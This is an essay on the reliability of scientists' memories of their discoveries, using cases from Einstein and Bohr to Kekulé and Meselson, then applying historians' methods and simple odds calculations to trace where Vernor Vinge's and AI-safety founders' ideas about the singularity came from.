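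If van Dongen is right, Einstein forgot that he had known of the experiment and misremembered his conviction as coming before his reading. Even so, much of the later testimony still stands. According to *From Drag to Invariance* (2025), Holton separated what Einstein said when asked about Michelson from what he volunteered. In the volunteered accounts, Einstein consistently named two other influences: Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water and the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves. Van Dongen does not dispute these, and he sees no reason to return to the old story in which Michelson's result produced relativity. The letters show what Einstein read in 1899, but not how much it affected him.

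### Planck and Bohr

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, thought discoverers were especially likely to misremember their own discoveries because they had since come to see their early work in light of what it led to. His most disputed example was Max Planck.

In 1900 Planck derived a formula for how much radiation a hot body gives off at each frequency. He imagined N resonators and divided their total energy into P equal elements of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. He counted the ways of sharing out the elements, which come to (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!), and used the logarithm of this number to calculate the resonators' entropy. Physicists later took the calculation to mean that a resonator's energy can only be a whole multiple of hν, and they dated quantum physics from it. In his Nobel lecture in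 1920, Planck recalled that all attempts to fit h into classical physics had failed, so h was either a fiction or something completely new.

Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck had no such discontinuity in mind in 1900. On his reading, the energy elements were a device for counting, and a resonator could still have any energy. In *Kuhnian Paradigms and the Birth of Quantum Physics*, Valls Cusiné summarises Kuhn as concluding that discontinuity played no key role in Planck's theory before 1910. Kuhn also cited Planck's vocabulary as evidence, since Planck replaced "resonators" with "oscillators" and "energy elements" with "energy quanta" only around 1910.

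Many historians disagreed with Kuhn. Martin Klein, for example, held that Planck had introduced something very new in 1900 and almost certainly knew it. Kuhn answered his critics in a 1984 article, "Revisiting Planck", which became the afterword to the 1987 reprint of his book. Staley, in *Reading Black-Body Theory*, takes the article as a sign of how much trouble Kuhn had convincing his contemporaries.

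Kragh (2000), in *Max Planck*, takes a milder view, that Planck did not immediately realise the consequences of his work and became a revolutionary against his will. Planck gave a similar account in a 1931 letter to the American physicist Robert Wood, in which he said the energy elements had been a purely formal assumption to which he had not given much thought. If Kuhn was right, this letter is more accurate than the Nobel lecture, although Planck wrote it eleven years after the lecture. The 1900 papers are still available to read, but historians disagree about whether Planck misremembered.

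From 1961 to 1964, Kuhn led a project to interview the physicists who had created quantum theory, and he and his colleagues conducted more than 200 interviews with 100 people. Potters (2026), in *Why would you expect me to remember that?*, describes how they questioned Niels Bohr about the model of the atom he published in 1913. Bohr had built it around the Balmer formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Kuhn or his colleague John Heilbron suspected, from hints in Bohr's letters and the published paper, that he had worked out a detailed model before he saw that the formula was relevant. Bohr called their questions "silly" and insisted that he could have done no significant work on models without the formula.

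Documents that came to light later proved that Bohr had done that work. Heilbron and Kuhn wrote in 1969 that "tricks of memory" like this were typical of the scientists they interviewed. Bohr could not imagine having done research that physicists no longer counted as proper physics. The mistake denied him credit, so vanity does not explain it. He was right, though, that spectra changed his thinking. After the Bohr family's letters became available, Heilbron returned to the question in *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom* (2013) and gave an important role to two colleagues, J. W. Nicholson and H. M. Hansen, who had drawn Bohr's attention to spectra.

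Kuhn found the interviews deeply frustrating. He complained in 1963 that "almost no one" could tell him much about where new ideas had come from. Most of the physicists were in their seventies or eighties, and he was asking about events more than forty years earlier. Yet many of them vividly described the people and institutions around them.

James Franck is a good example of what such a witness can offer. His 1914 experiments with Gustav Hertz later became famous as the first confirmation of Bohr's model. Franck told Kuhn that he had not heard of Bohr's paper when he and Hertz wrote theirs, and that he read it in 1916, while in hospital as a soldier. He did not know whether he had heard of it in between. The 1914 paper does not mention Bohr, which fits his account. Although the hospital stay helped to date the reading, Kuhn showed little interest in it and went back to asking about Bohr's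 ideas.

### Krebs and Meselson

The historian Frederic Holmes went through laboratory records with the scientists who had made them. In 1932 Hans Krebs published the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver turns ammonia into urea. He recalled in 1973 that the crucial finding came while he was testing mixtures of ammonium and various amino acids, when one of them, ornithine, made urea form exceptionally fast. Five years later he recovered the notebook of those experiments from his assistant's widow. Holmes writes in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography* that he and Krebs easily found the experiment, and that Krebs agreed its result had been striking. Krebs said he had tried ornithine only because he was systematically testing all sorts of substances, "without any too specific ideas".

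Holmes doubted this. The notebook showed that Krebs had mostly tested a few common substances under different conditions, and ornithine appeared suddenly in a series that seemed to be moving away from amino acids. Holmes obtained the supplier's 1932 catalogue and found that ornithine was one of the most expensive amino acids listed, while Krebs had a very tight budget. Krebs had also told him he had briefly thought that one of the two nitrogen atoms in urea might come directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has a second nitrogen-containing group, so Holmes conjectured that this idea had led Krebs to try it, and that the surprising result had made him forget why.

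Krebs read the conjecture, thought about it "again and again", and stood by his own memory. Holmes eventually decided that he could not settle the matter, since someone might, for example, have had a small sample of ornithine to spare. If Krebs was mistaken, he had forgotten a short-lived hypothesis. He was right about which experiment had mattered and what it had shown.

Matthew Meselson's memories were much more vivid. In 1957 he and Franklin Stahl showed that when DNA copies itself, each new molecule keeps half of the old one. They grew bacteria in heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen and spun their DNA in a centrifuge, where heavy, half-heavy and light DNA settled in separate bands. Thirty years later Meselson told Holmes about a first attempt that he had botched by mixing up the tubes. He remembered developing the film at night and seeing three sharp bands where there should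 have been two. He knew from the middle band that the question was settled, and he ran yelling across the street to a party.

In 1992 Meselson found the centrifuge log and the films. The log lists an earlier run in October 1957, and the labels on its tubes fit his description of how he had set it up. But none of its films has three bands. The margin of the log has a sketch of three bands, apparently in Meselson's hand, so Holmes suggested that Meselson had drawn what he expected to see and later remembered seeing it. When Holmes first told him that the bands were missing, Meselson said, "maybe I dreamt that." He did not accept Holmes's explanation, but they later spent more than three hours with the documents without finding a better one. They did agree that the films contain the first signs that the experiment would work.

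Holmes thought that historians were too quick to discard a memory when it conflicts with a document. Nobody would have known from the log alone that Meselson had such a moment, and much of what scientists told Holmes proved "remarkably accurate" when he checked it. He became less confident after a colleague interviewed him about his own career. Holmes could not recall a single event from one whole year of graduate school. When the colleague suggested what might have influenced him to take up an early research topic, he had no memory to check the suggestion against and could not tell whether it was true.

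### Kekulé

The German chemist August Kekulé told the most famous story of this kind in 1890, at a Berlin celebration of the 25th anniversary of his theory that benzene's six carbon atoms form a closed chain. He said the idea had come to him in Ghent, when he was dozing by the fire and saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes until one seized its own tail.

Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates Kekulé's dream of a snake biting its tail to early 1862, if it happened as he described it. No document from the time records the dream, and Kekulé's 1865 paper does not mention it. The paper's formulas do not look much like a snake biting its tail either. He drew the carbon atoms as a row of sausage shapes, with arrows showing that the two ends join, and did not say that they form a hexagon.

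Other documents make the long delay believable. In 1861 and 1862 chemists thought that benzene came in two forms and that a related compound with only five carbon atoms existed. Either would have ruled out Kekulé's ring, but research in 1863 and 1864 showed that both beliefs were wrong. Kekulé's wife died in 1863, and for more than a year afterward he could barely work. In January 1865 he wrote to his friend Adolf Baeyer that in his clearer moments he had "dreamed a lot and sometimes even concocted theories". He did not mention a snake, and he may only have meant that his mind had wandered.

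John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky argued in 1984 that Kekulé's dream had played no part in his discovery. Other sceptics have accused him of inventing it to amuse his audience or to claim priority over rivals, and one chemist thought him a fraud. *The Fictitious Kekulé-dream* (Tansjö, 1993), also sceptical of the dream, nevertheless calls his 1865 paper the most brilliant scientific prediction in organic chemistry.

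Rocke defends Kekulé's sincerity. Nobody was contesting Kekulé's priority in 1890, so he didn't need a false story to protect it. Kekulé warned his audience that a scientist must do much more than dream, and they took him seriously. Other scientists have also described sudden inspirations. These are good arguments that Kekulé wasn't lying, but they do little to show that the scene happened. Rocke accepts that Kekulé may have misremembered it, and that nobody can document a private mental event.

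Kekulé may also have owed more to other chemists than he realised. By 1862 he had seen the hexagon that Auguste Laurent used in 1854 as a symbol for a related compound, and the circle that Joseph Loschmidt used in 1861 for the unknown core of benzene. Rocke points out that, unlike Kekulé, neither man gave evidence for a ring of linked atoms, but he allows that their drawings may have influenced Kekulé unconsciously. If they did, Kekulé could have remembered correctly that the idea came to him in a dream without knowing that the drawings had contributed to it.

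Historians now question a similar scene in Werner Heisenberg's memoirs, published in English in 1971, in which he described working out the new quantum mechanics on the island of Helgoland in 1925. Dahn (2025), in *Demythologizing quantum history*, calls the story "dubious at best". Chodos (2025), in *A complementary perspective on quantum history*, replied that historians, who look for connections between people, find it hard to give much credit to a single act of discovery. He offered a working physicist's view to complement theirs.

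### Recording scientists at work

All these comparisons depend on what the scientists happened to write down. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar made his own record in the 1990s, when he spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He taped their weekly meetings because he had found that scientists came up with many of their new ideas there. *How scientists think* (Dunbar, 1997) reports that he followed 19 research projects and interviewed the scientists before and after they presented their work.

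Dunbar analysed the analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. Two coders counted an analogy whenever a scientist used other knowledge to explain or change a concept, and left out simple remarks that one thing was like another. Of the 99 analogies they counted, 40 were within the same organism, 57 were with another organism, and only two came from outside biology, one of which compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both of these to explain something rather than to form a hypothesis. Dunbar suspected that many of the striking comparisons in the history of science, including Kekulé's snake, were also used to explain a discovery after it had been made.

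In interviews after the meetings, the scientists "rarely remembered" the analogies. Dunbar does not say how many they remembered, or how many scientists he asked. He gives more detail about one discovery, which he recorded. A young researcher presented a puzzling result about where certain immune cells go in the body. Through a series of analogies and inferences, the group worked out that two separate mechanisms were responsible, where everyone had assumed one. They shouted with excitement when they realised this. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that the group had done the reasoning together.

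This case involves one researcher and one discovery, and forgetting the steps is different from inventing false ones. But a week is short compared with the decades in the other cases, and the researcher was a professional with good reason to care. Dunbar compares the analogies to scaffolding, which people discard once the new concept is in place. Laboratory experiments by Schunn and Dunbar also suggest that one problem can affect how people think about another without their noticing any analogy between them.

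Dunbar found that many of the key steps are not recorded in laboratory notebooks either. A historian who checks a memoir against a notebook may therefore be comparing two records that omit the same steps. In one of the laboratories, he also found that 30% of the inferences had more than one contributor, which neither a memoir nor a private notebook is likely to show. Mailing-list archives are better for this because they preserve conversations as they happened, but they don't record what the members were reading or saying elsewhere.

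### What the cases have in common

The scientists remembered outward events better than their own reasoning. Darwin did read Malthus in the autumn of 1838, Krebs correctly identified his decisive experiment, and Meselson did have a failed first run. They had more trouble remembering the order of their ideas, the hypotheses they had dropped and the help they had received. The clear errors historians have found usually made the past look more like what the scientist, or science in general, later believed. A founder of AI safety who made the same kind of mistake would be most likely to forget the arguments that the field has since abandoned.

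We can't tell from this evidence how often such memories are wrong. Historians have more reason to write about a famous scientist's faulty memory than about an accurate one, and readers have more reason to repeat the story. Kuhn and Heilbron described the errors they found as typical, while Holmes was impressed by how much proved accurate, but none of them published a count. To get an error rate, someone would have to list all the checkable claims in a set of memoirs before opening the archives, then report the result for each one.

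Errors could also be more common than the published cases suggest, because historians can catch a mistake only where a document survives to contradict it. Without the papers that turned up later, Bohr's denial would still look like good evidence.

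## How do historians weigh a memory against a document?

Oral historians record people's memories and use them as evidence, so they have argued more than most historians about what a memory is worth. The British social historian Paul Thompson wrote the best-known defence of the method, *The Voice of the Past* (1978). He treated interviews as sources of facts and thought historians should check them for contradictions and compare them with other sources, as they would a letter or a report. In *Oral History and the Historian*, he says that almost every major historian up to the eighteenth century, including Herodotus and Bede, trusted oral sources more than documents alone.

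The Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli thought mistaken memories were valuable too. *The Peculiarities of Oral History* (Portelli, 1981) discusses a worker from the steel town of Terni whom the police killed in 1949. The worker, Luigi Trastulli, was at a rally against NATO, according to History Matters. More than half of the workers Portelli interviewed placed the death in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs at the steelworks. Portelli accepted the 1949 date and took the error as evidence that the workers remembered those years as one long struggle, with Trastulli as its symbol.

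A founder's mistakes might be informative in the same way. Bohr's denial that he had worked on atomic models before he saw the Balmer formula shows what he later counted as proper physics. But historians usually need a document to establish that a memory is mistaken before they can ask what the mistake means. Portelli agreed that the factual check comes first, and he also had many witnesses who made the same mistake. When a sick old Communist leader told him, as fact, a daydream about nearly overturning the party's postwar policy, Portelli took it more seriously because someone in another part of Italy told the same story. A single founder who gets the year of a book wrong may simply have misremembered it.

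Portelli also objected to trusting people's memories more when they write them down. He described an American historian who doubted the value of recording what Earl Browder, a former leader of the US Communist Party, remembered of the 1950s. Yet the historian admitted that he would have presumed a memoir by Browder reliable, though it would have been written just as long after the events. So the only advantage of an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about 1997, compared with an interview he might have given in 2008, is that he had more time to think, and that time also let him arrange the story.

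Historians of recent science often have both living witnesses and many documents, and they use each to make sense of the other. A letter can remind a scientist of a forgotten dispute or correct a date, and the scientist can explain why a notebook suddenly changes subject. Soraya de Chadarevian's 1997 essay is about using interviews this way, and *Hidden from History* (2010) rates it among the best and fullest discussions of the subject. Hoddeson (2006), in *The conflict of memories and documents*, discusses the practical dilemmas that arise when the two disagree.

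Interviewers have to decide when to show a witness the documents. Documents help people remember, but afterwards nobody can tell what the person remembered from what they had just read. The historian Paula Hamilton points out that an interviewer who knows the written record also asks questions that shape the answers. It is safest to record the memory first and show the documents later. Holmes could test Krebs's memory of his decisive experiment because Krebs had described it five years before he recovered the notebook.

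*What oral historians and historians of science can learn from each other* (2019) contrasts the well-developed criticism that historians of science apply to scientists' autobiographies with their less careful approach to interviews. It recommends that they apply the same criticism to interviews, which seems right, since a scientist's memory is no more reliable in an interview than in an autobiography.

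### Proving influence

A document can confirm a date or a meeting, but influence is harder to confirm. Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought, doubted that a person's own word could establish it at all. In *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, Skinner (1966) gave the example of Henry James, who acknowledged Jane Austen's influence. Skinner argued that a historian who accepts this has learned only that James claimed the influence. People who name a source may have got its ideas second-hand. They may want to associate themselves with a greater or more fashionable authority, or to hide a less interesting or more dangerous source. Skinner thought that historians could construct several equally plausible theories of this kind and had no procedure for choosing between them.

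This is too pessimistic, because the theories are more plausible in some cases than in others. When Yudkowsky told a mailing list in 1996 that he had come across the idea of the singularity in the postscript to a short story, he wasn't obviously boasting, and anyone can look up the postscript. But Skinner was right that looking it up supports only the statement about where Yudkowsky came across the idea, not a claim of influence.

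Skinner later gave testimony of this kind himself, in an interview with Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki, *On Encountering the Past*. He warned that it is easy to tidy up the historical record and even to invent it unintentionally. As a young man he had felt sure that every work of political philosophy had a political context that would help explain it. He said he did not know where this confidence came from, but suspected it "must have owed a great deal" to reading the philosopher R. G. Collingwood. "Must have" shows that he was inferring a likely cause rather than remembering one, a distinction most witnesses do not mark.

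Historians also claim influence without any testimony, on the strength of a resemblance between two texts. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Skinner set three conditions for saying that writer A influenced writer B:

- The two doctrines are genuinely similar.
- B could not have found the doctrine in anyone but A.
- The probability that the similarity is a coincidence is very low.

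He said that two standard claims, that Hobbes influenced Locke and that Bolingbroke influenced Burke, demonstrably fail the test.

Even showing that two ideas are similar is harder than it looks. The medieval writer Marsilius of Padua distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's role as lawmakers, and modern scholars have debated whether he founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner pointed out that the doctrine grew out of a discussion of Roman history that began some two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius was adapting Aristotle, not writing about political freedom.

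It helps to break an idea into parts before comparing it with another. Knight (2012) recommends this in *Unit-Ideas Unleashed*, while defending Arthur Lovejoy, an earlier historian of ideas whose method Skinner had attacked. The worry about superhuman AI includes at least the claims that machines can become more capable than people, that they could then improve very quickly, and that their goals might be bad for us. A founder could have taken the claim about speed from Vinge and come to the one about goals years later by another route. Whether Vinge influenced the founder would then depend on which claim we mean.

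Historians can also mistake shared sources for influence. The notes of Walter Moyle, an Englishman who wrote about Roman government around 1700, show that he took most of his history directly from the classical authors, although he looks like a follower of Machiavelli.

Skinner's conditions are almost impossible to meet when an idea is already circulating widely. By the late 1990s, a member of the Extropians list could have come across runaway machine improvement in Vinge, in Good, in science fiction or in other members' messages, so no historian could show that it came from only one of them. Independent invention is also more likely when many people are thinking about the same machines and trends. Knight cites the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum's comparison with archaeology, where researchers sometimes find that a people independently invented a technology others already had. Skinner later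 strengthened the last condition to require that B could not have developed the idea independently, and admitted that this would be very hard to satisfy.

Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish article on tracing influences, concluded that it is "practically impossible to prove intellectual influence". That is probably true if proof means excluding every alternative. But that standard rejects real influences along with imaginary ones. Someone who had read both Vinge and Good could never count as having got the idea from either, because the other could always have been the source. Knight observes that a cause need not be necessary for its effect, since something else might have played a similar role. A reader who first met the idea in Vinge was still influenced by Vinge, even if they would have met it in Good two years later.

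The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a more workable test for literary borrowing in a passage of *Verbal Behavior* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation has republished. He asks for a similar text that the author could have read, and for evidence that the author was unlikely to write his or her own text for other reasons. Because likelihood can be a matter of degree, a historian can use this test without ruling anything out completely.

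### How documents mislead

Documents have faults too. In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because it gives a false picture of how the scientists thought, not because it gets the facts wrong. In a standard biology paper, scientists present their results as if they had gathered them with no expectations, and ask whether the results mean anything only in the discussion. Medawar said that scientists really start from a hypothesis, which determines what experiments they do and which observations they consider relevant. He wanted them to put the discussion first.

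Medawar admitted to some exaggeration, and he left it to later speakers to provide evidence. But Darwin's claim to have collected facts without any theory follows the convention Medawar described, and Darwin's notebooks show that the claim was false. So if a memoir and a published paper disagree about the order in which an author had ideas, historians should not automatically trust the paper. A private letter or notebook is usually better evidence of that order.

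Medawar also mocked the section on previous work, in which authors concede that others have "dimly groped" towards the truths they themselves are about to reveal. Authors can add citations after the thinking is over, sometimes to associate themselves with respected people. Quentin Skinner suspected this motive, among others, in people who name their influences.

Mailing-list posts are less formal, but people write many of them to win arguments. When Skinner reread an article about Hobbes that he had published in 1964, he was astonished by how aggressive and self-confident it was. He told Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki that he couldn't believe he had felt nearly as confident as he had tried to sound. He may be wrong, since he was recalling a feeling from several decades earlier. But the article can't settle the question, because a young scholar attacking his elders would be expected to sound confident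 whether or not he had private doubts. Similarly, a teenager's post announcing the meaning of life on the Extropians list can't show how confident the teenager felt.

A text can be older or newer than its date suggests. Readers long took Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* for a celebration of the revolution of 1688, until Peter Laslett showed in 1960 that Locke had written most of it almost ten years earlier, to oppose Charles II. Web pages are more often newer than they look, as with "Staring Into The Singularity". An archived copy proves that a version existed by the day somebody saved it, but not how long before. A quotation in somebody else's dated message proves the same about the quoted words, and the original author can't quietly revise it.

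Some documents are only memories that someone has written down. Portelli noticed that the police report on the death in Terni begins, "According to verbal information taken". He added that in Italian trials, the record of what a witness had said was the judge's own version, dictated to a clerk in legal language.

### What silence shows

Historians often have to interpret the absence of a document. Failing to find a mention of Good in a founder's early messages is evidence that the founder had not heard of him, but its strength depends on how likely it is that the founder would have mentioned Good after reading him and that the message would have survived where the historian looked.

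People sometimes have reasons not to mention a source. Skinner noted that Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes. But Hobbes was notorious for his supposed atheism, so a cautious writer who had learned from him might well have kept quiet about the influence. Einstein's 1905 paper doesn't name Michelson and Morley, although he had almost certainly read about their experiment. More often there is no motive. People writing to a mailing list assume the other members have read the same books, so they see no need to list them.

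Survival matters just as much. The public Extropians archive lacks the list's early years, so the absence of a message from 1993 shows nothing about what members were discussing then. Later years are better. If a member sent hundreds of messages about machine intelligence over several years and never once referred to Good, that would be real evidence, though not conclusive, that Good's paper had not been important to them. (Searching for it is a nuisance, because "good" is such a common word.)

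The absence of earlier mentions in the surviving record is just as hard to interpret. A historian who finds that someone's earliest surviving use of the word "singularity" is in a 1996 message can't infer that they learned it that year unless the message or other evidence indicates that it was new to them.

### A checklist

Six questions help in judging a founder's account.

1. How much time had passed? The first year or two matter most, so an account given after twenty years may be little worse than one given after ten.
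2. Do the retellings agree? If they conflict, at least one is wrong, and the conflict shows which part of the story to distrust. Agreement proves less. Atkinson, in *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, drew on two series of interviews some fifteen years apart and found that people reproduce life stories that have become "well sedimented".
3. Is the account independent of the record? A founder who has just reread an old post can repeat it accurately without remembering anything. Yudkowsky's reluctance to reread his early writings makes his 2008 essay less accurate than it might have been, but where it matches the 1997 messages, the match is more impressive.
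4. Does the statement go against the speaker's interest? People seldom invent a story that costs them credit. They can still misremember one, as Bohr did. It can also be hard to tell what is in someone's interest, and some sociologists treat all such accounts as performances for an audience.
5. Is there dated corroboration? The best kind is a document from the time that names the source and describes what the person took from it. A document showing only that they owned or had read the book is weaker.
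6. Where else could the idea have come from? The historian should list the other books, people and discussions available to the founder at the time, and include the possibility that the founder worked it out alone.

### A worked example

Historians rarely put numbers on these judgements, but a simple calculation shows how they combine. The figures here are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

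Suppose a historian wants to know whether a certain book influenced a certain founder. Before looking at the evidence, the historian puts the odds at 1 to 1. In an interview twenty years later, the founder says the book was an influence. The historian estimates that 60% of people in this position would say so if the book had influenced them, and that 30% would say so by honest mistake if it had not. The testimony is therefore twice as likely if the influence was real, so the odds double to 2 to 1.

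The historian then finds a post from the year in question in which the founder credits the book with the idea. Suppose such a post is twelve times as likely if the influence was real. To combine the evidence, the historian multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

1 × 2 × 12 = 24

The odds are now 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the testimony and the post are independent evidence. They are not independent if the founder reread the post the night before the interview. The founder would then probably name the book whether or not it had been an influence, say 90% of the time in both cases. The testimony's ratio would be 1 instead of 2, and the odds would be 1 × 1 × 12, or 12 to 1. If the founder also had some memory of their own to draw on, the ratio might be 1.2, which would give odds of 14.4 to 1.

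Rereading the post halves the odds in this example, but the probability falls only from 96% to 92%, because the post supplies most of the evidence. Rereading matters more when the document is weak evidence. Suppose the idea was already circulating and the post shows only that the founder had read the book, as many people on the list had. Such a post might be only three times as likely if the influence was real as if it was not. With independent testimony, the odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. If the founder had reread the post, they are 3 to 1, or 75%.

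The result also depends on the starting odds. A historian who has worked through the list of other possible sources may think the book had only a one-in-four chance of having been an influence, so the odds start at 1 to 3. The original evidence then gives 8 to 1 instead of 24 to 1, and rereading the post brings this down to 4 to 1.

The same calculation applies when the surviving archive doesn't mention the book. Suppose the historian starts with a 50% probability that the book influenced a founder. If there were a 30% chance that an influenced founder would have mentioned it there, and no chance that an uninfluenced one would, the lack of a mention lowers the probability of influence to about 41%. If the chance of a mention were 90%, because the archive is very complete and the founder very talkative, the probability of influence would fall to about 9%.

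The easiest mistake is to count one memory several times. If a founder repeats a settled story in five interviews, the last four add almost nothing to the first. When each interview is given a ratio of 2, the odds should therefore stay close to 2 to 1. Treating the interviews as independent would multiply the ratios and give 32 to 1, which is stronger than the original interview and the dated post combined.

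## Where did Vinge's idea of the singularity come from?

Over more than a decade, Vernor Vinge told interviewers how he came to the idea of the singularity. In 2003 he implied to Blaschke that he had reached it independently of I. J. Good, and this is the most important claim to check against Vinge's own writings.

Vinge traced the idea to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in March 1966. According to Wikipedia's article on the story, its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence and a wireless link to a computer. Vinge told Blaschke that the ending mentions how radically such a technology might change things, though he did not yet have a word for it.

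The obvious next story was about a human with the same advantages. In his commentary in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), Vinge recalled that he once tried to write such a story and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. The letter has not surfaced, so this rests on Vinge's memory. Campbell died in 1971, so Vinge was recalling the rejection at least sixteen years later. But people don't often invent rejections, and a young writer would remember one from Campbell. If the anecdote is true, Vinge ran into the problem of describing a superhuman mind more than ten years before he called it a singularity.

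### Five retellings

Vinge traced the word to a panel at the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The earliest retelling discussed here is from a 2001 interview with *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes. He told the story again in 2003, in 2008 and on a podcast, Danaylov's *Vernor Vinge* (2011). In March 2012 he repeated it on *Wired*'s Geek's Guide to the Galaxy podcast, in an interview that arclein (2012) reposted in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*. Four of these five accounts compare as follows.

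| Interview | Where he first used the word | Who he said was there | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locus*, 2001, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction | A "scientific panel" in 1982 | Nobody named in the quoted passage | The word, and apparently a conclusion he drew from older ideas |
| Blaschke, 2003 | A panel at AAAI-82, Carnegie Mellon | Nobody named | The word; his stories already had the idea |
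| *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, 2008 | A panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982 | Hans Moravec | He did not say |
| Geek's Guide, 2012, reposted by arclein | An AI conference in 1982, "I think" | Marvin Minsky, Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan | Probably only the word |

Vinge gives the same year, panel and word each time he tells the story. (In 2003 he also said that his concept had not changed much "since 1981", a moment after giving the date as 1982, but this looks like a slip.) This consistency is less reassuring than it seems, because he had told the story often enough for its details to become fixed.

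Vinge was less consistent about how he came to the idea. In 2001 he said it "occurred to" him on the panel that once machines matched human intelligence, the future would soon become unknowable. In 2003 he said the thought was in his early fiction, and by 2012 he thought it had probably been "lurking out there" already and that he had supplied only the term. The Campbell anecdote supports the later versions. They are also less flattering to Vinge, who claimed less credit each time, and that is some reason to believe them. But it is easy to be modest when everybody calls you the inventor of the singularity, so I would not give his modesty much weight.

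Vinge's story about Moravec also changed. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, later became well known for predicting that machines would overtake people. In 2008 Vinge said they had first met at the conference, and that Moravec "already knew all this" and agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and intelligible to someone taking part, and "I intend to ride that curve". Four years later Vinge gave the same punchline to an unnamed friend in robotics, "long, long ago", without mentioning the conference. In this version the friend objected to the claim that the future would be unintelligible and said nothing about the word. Although this is surely the same conversation, the story is better evidence that Moravec disagreed with Vinge about unintelligibility than of what anyone said in August 1982.

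### Looking for the panel

The basic facts about the conference are correct. AAAI's page gives the dates as 18–20 August 1982 and the hosts as Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. It lists the organisers but no panels. ML Anthology's *AAAI 1982* lists 104 technical papers, but nobody would expect a discussion with science fiction writers to be among them. No full programme or second witness to the discussion has turned up.

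Minsky, at least, was very probably at the conference. A later conference notice (AAAI, 1984) lists him as the association's president for 1981–82. He also wrote the afterword to the 1984 edition of Vinge's *True Names* (1984), so the two had a documented connection within two years of the panel. Vinge's wording in 2012 leaves it unclear whether Minsky sat on the panel or only attended the conference. Sheckley and Hogan, the two science fiction writers Vinge placed on the panel, had both died by the time of that interview and could not correct him.

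Somebody may yet find a witness. In 1982 many computer scientists read science fiction and discussed it by email. SF-LOVERS Digest (1982), sent out that winter from a computer at the research institute SRI, carried readers' comments on "True Names" in its issue of 7 December. The issues from late August and September would be a sensible place to look for a message from someone who had just come home from Pittsburgh.

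The best evidence for the date is the column Vinge wrote for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his essays. A monthly magazine needs its copy in advance, so he must have been using the word by the autumn of 1982. The column doesn't show whether he said it aloud before he wrote it down. If *Omni* worked five or six months ahead, he may have drafted the column before the conference. Either way, his recollection was off by a few months at most, which is very good after twenty or thirty years. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* has asked readers for an earlier example than *Omni*, and as of November 2023 it had none.

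### When Good and von Neumann appear

Before 1993, Vinge wrote about the singularity mainly as a problem for fiction writers. In the *Omni* column he wrote, without naming a predecessor, that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He said this already haunted a number of science fiction writers, because they could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between.

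Vinge's 1987 commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, is similar. In the lines quoted by Leggiere (1998), he says that he tried a simple extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought the best a writer can do is creep up to the edge. He mentions neither Good nor von Neumann in these lines.

Vinge discusses both John von Neumann and I. J. Good in the paper he gave at the NASA symposium in March 1993. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) is a version that includes his annotated list of sources. He quotes a 1958 tribute to von Neumann by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation in which technological progress seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge then quotes Good on the intelligence explosion. He thought each man had part of the idea. Von Neumann seemed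 to mean ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

In 2001 Vinge told *Locus* that he had tried to look for precursors when he wrote the NASA paper. The paper supports this, since he headed its source list with "an occasional plea for bibliographical help" and mentioned getting pointers from people on the internet. So he was looking for predecessors in about 1992 and 1993. Ten years later he used the phrase "I've discovered" about Good's paper, which is a natural way to describe the result of that search.

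His silence about Good before then is only weak evidence that he hadn't read him. A 900-word magazine column has no room for references, and few authors cite sources in the commentary on their own short stories, so we would expect these texts to look much the same even if Vinge had read Good in 1970.

### Could Vinge have forgotten reading Good?

Good's 1965 paper almost certainly came too late to influence "Bookworm, Run!". Leggiere dates the story to the early 1960s, when Vinge was in his teens. Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), which reproduces a 1995 interview, says that he sold his first story in 1964. This could have been "Apartness", published in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965. But Vinge said in 2012 that his story about intelligence amplification was the first he wrote that sold. If the 1964 sale was "Apartness", he had already written "Bookworm, Run!" by then.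 Both statements are recollections, but the printed record supports them, because *Analog* would have bought a story for its March 1966 issue some months earlier.

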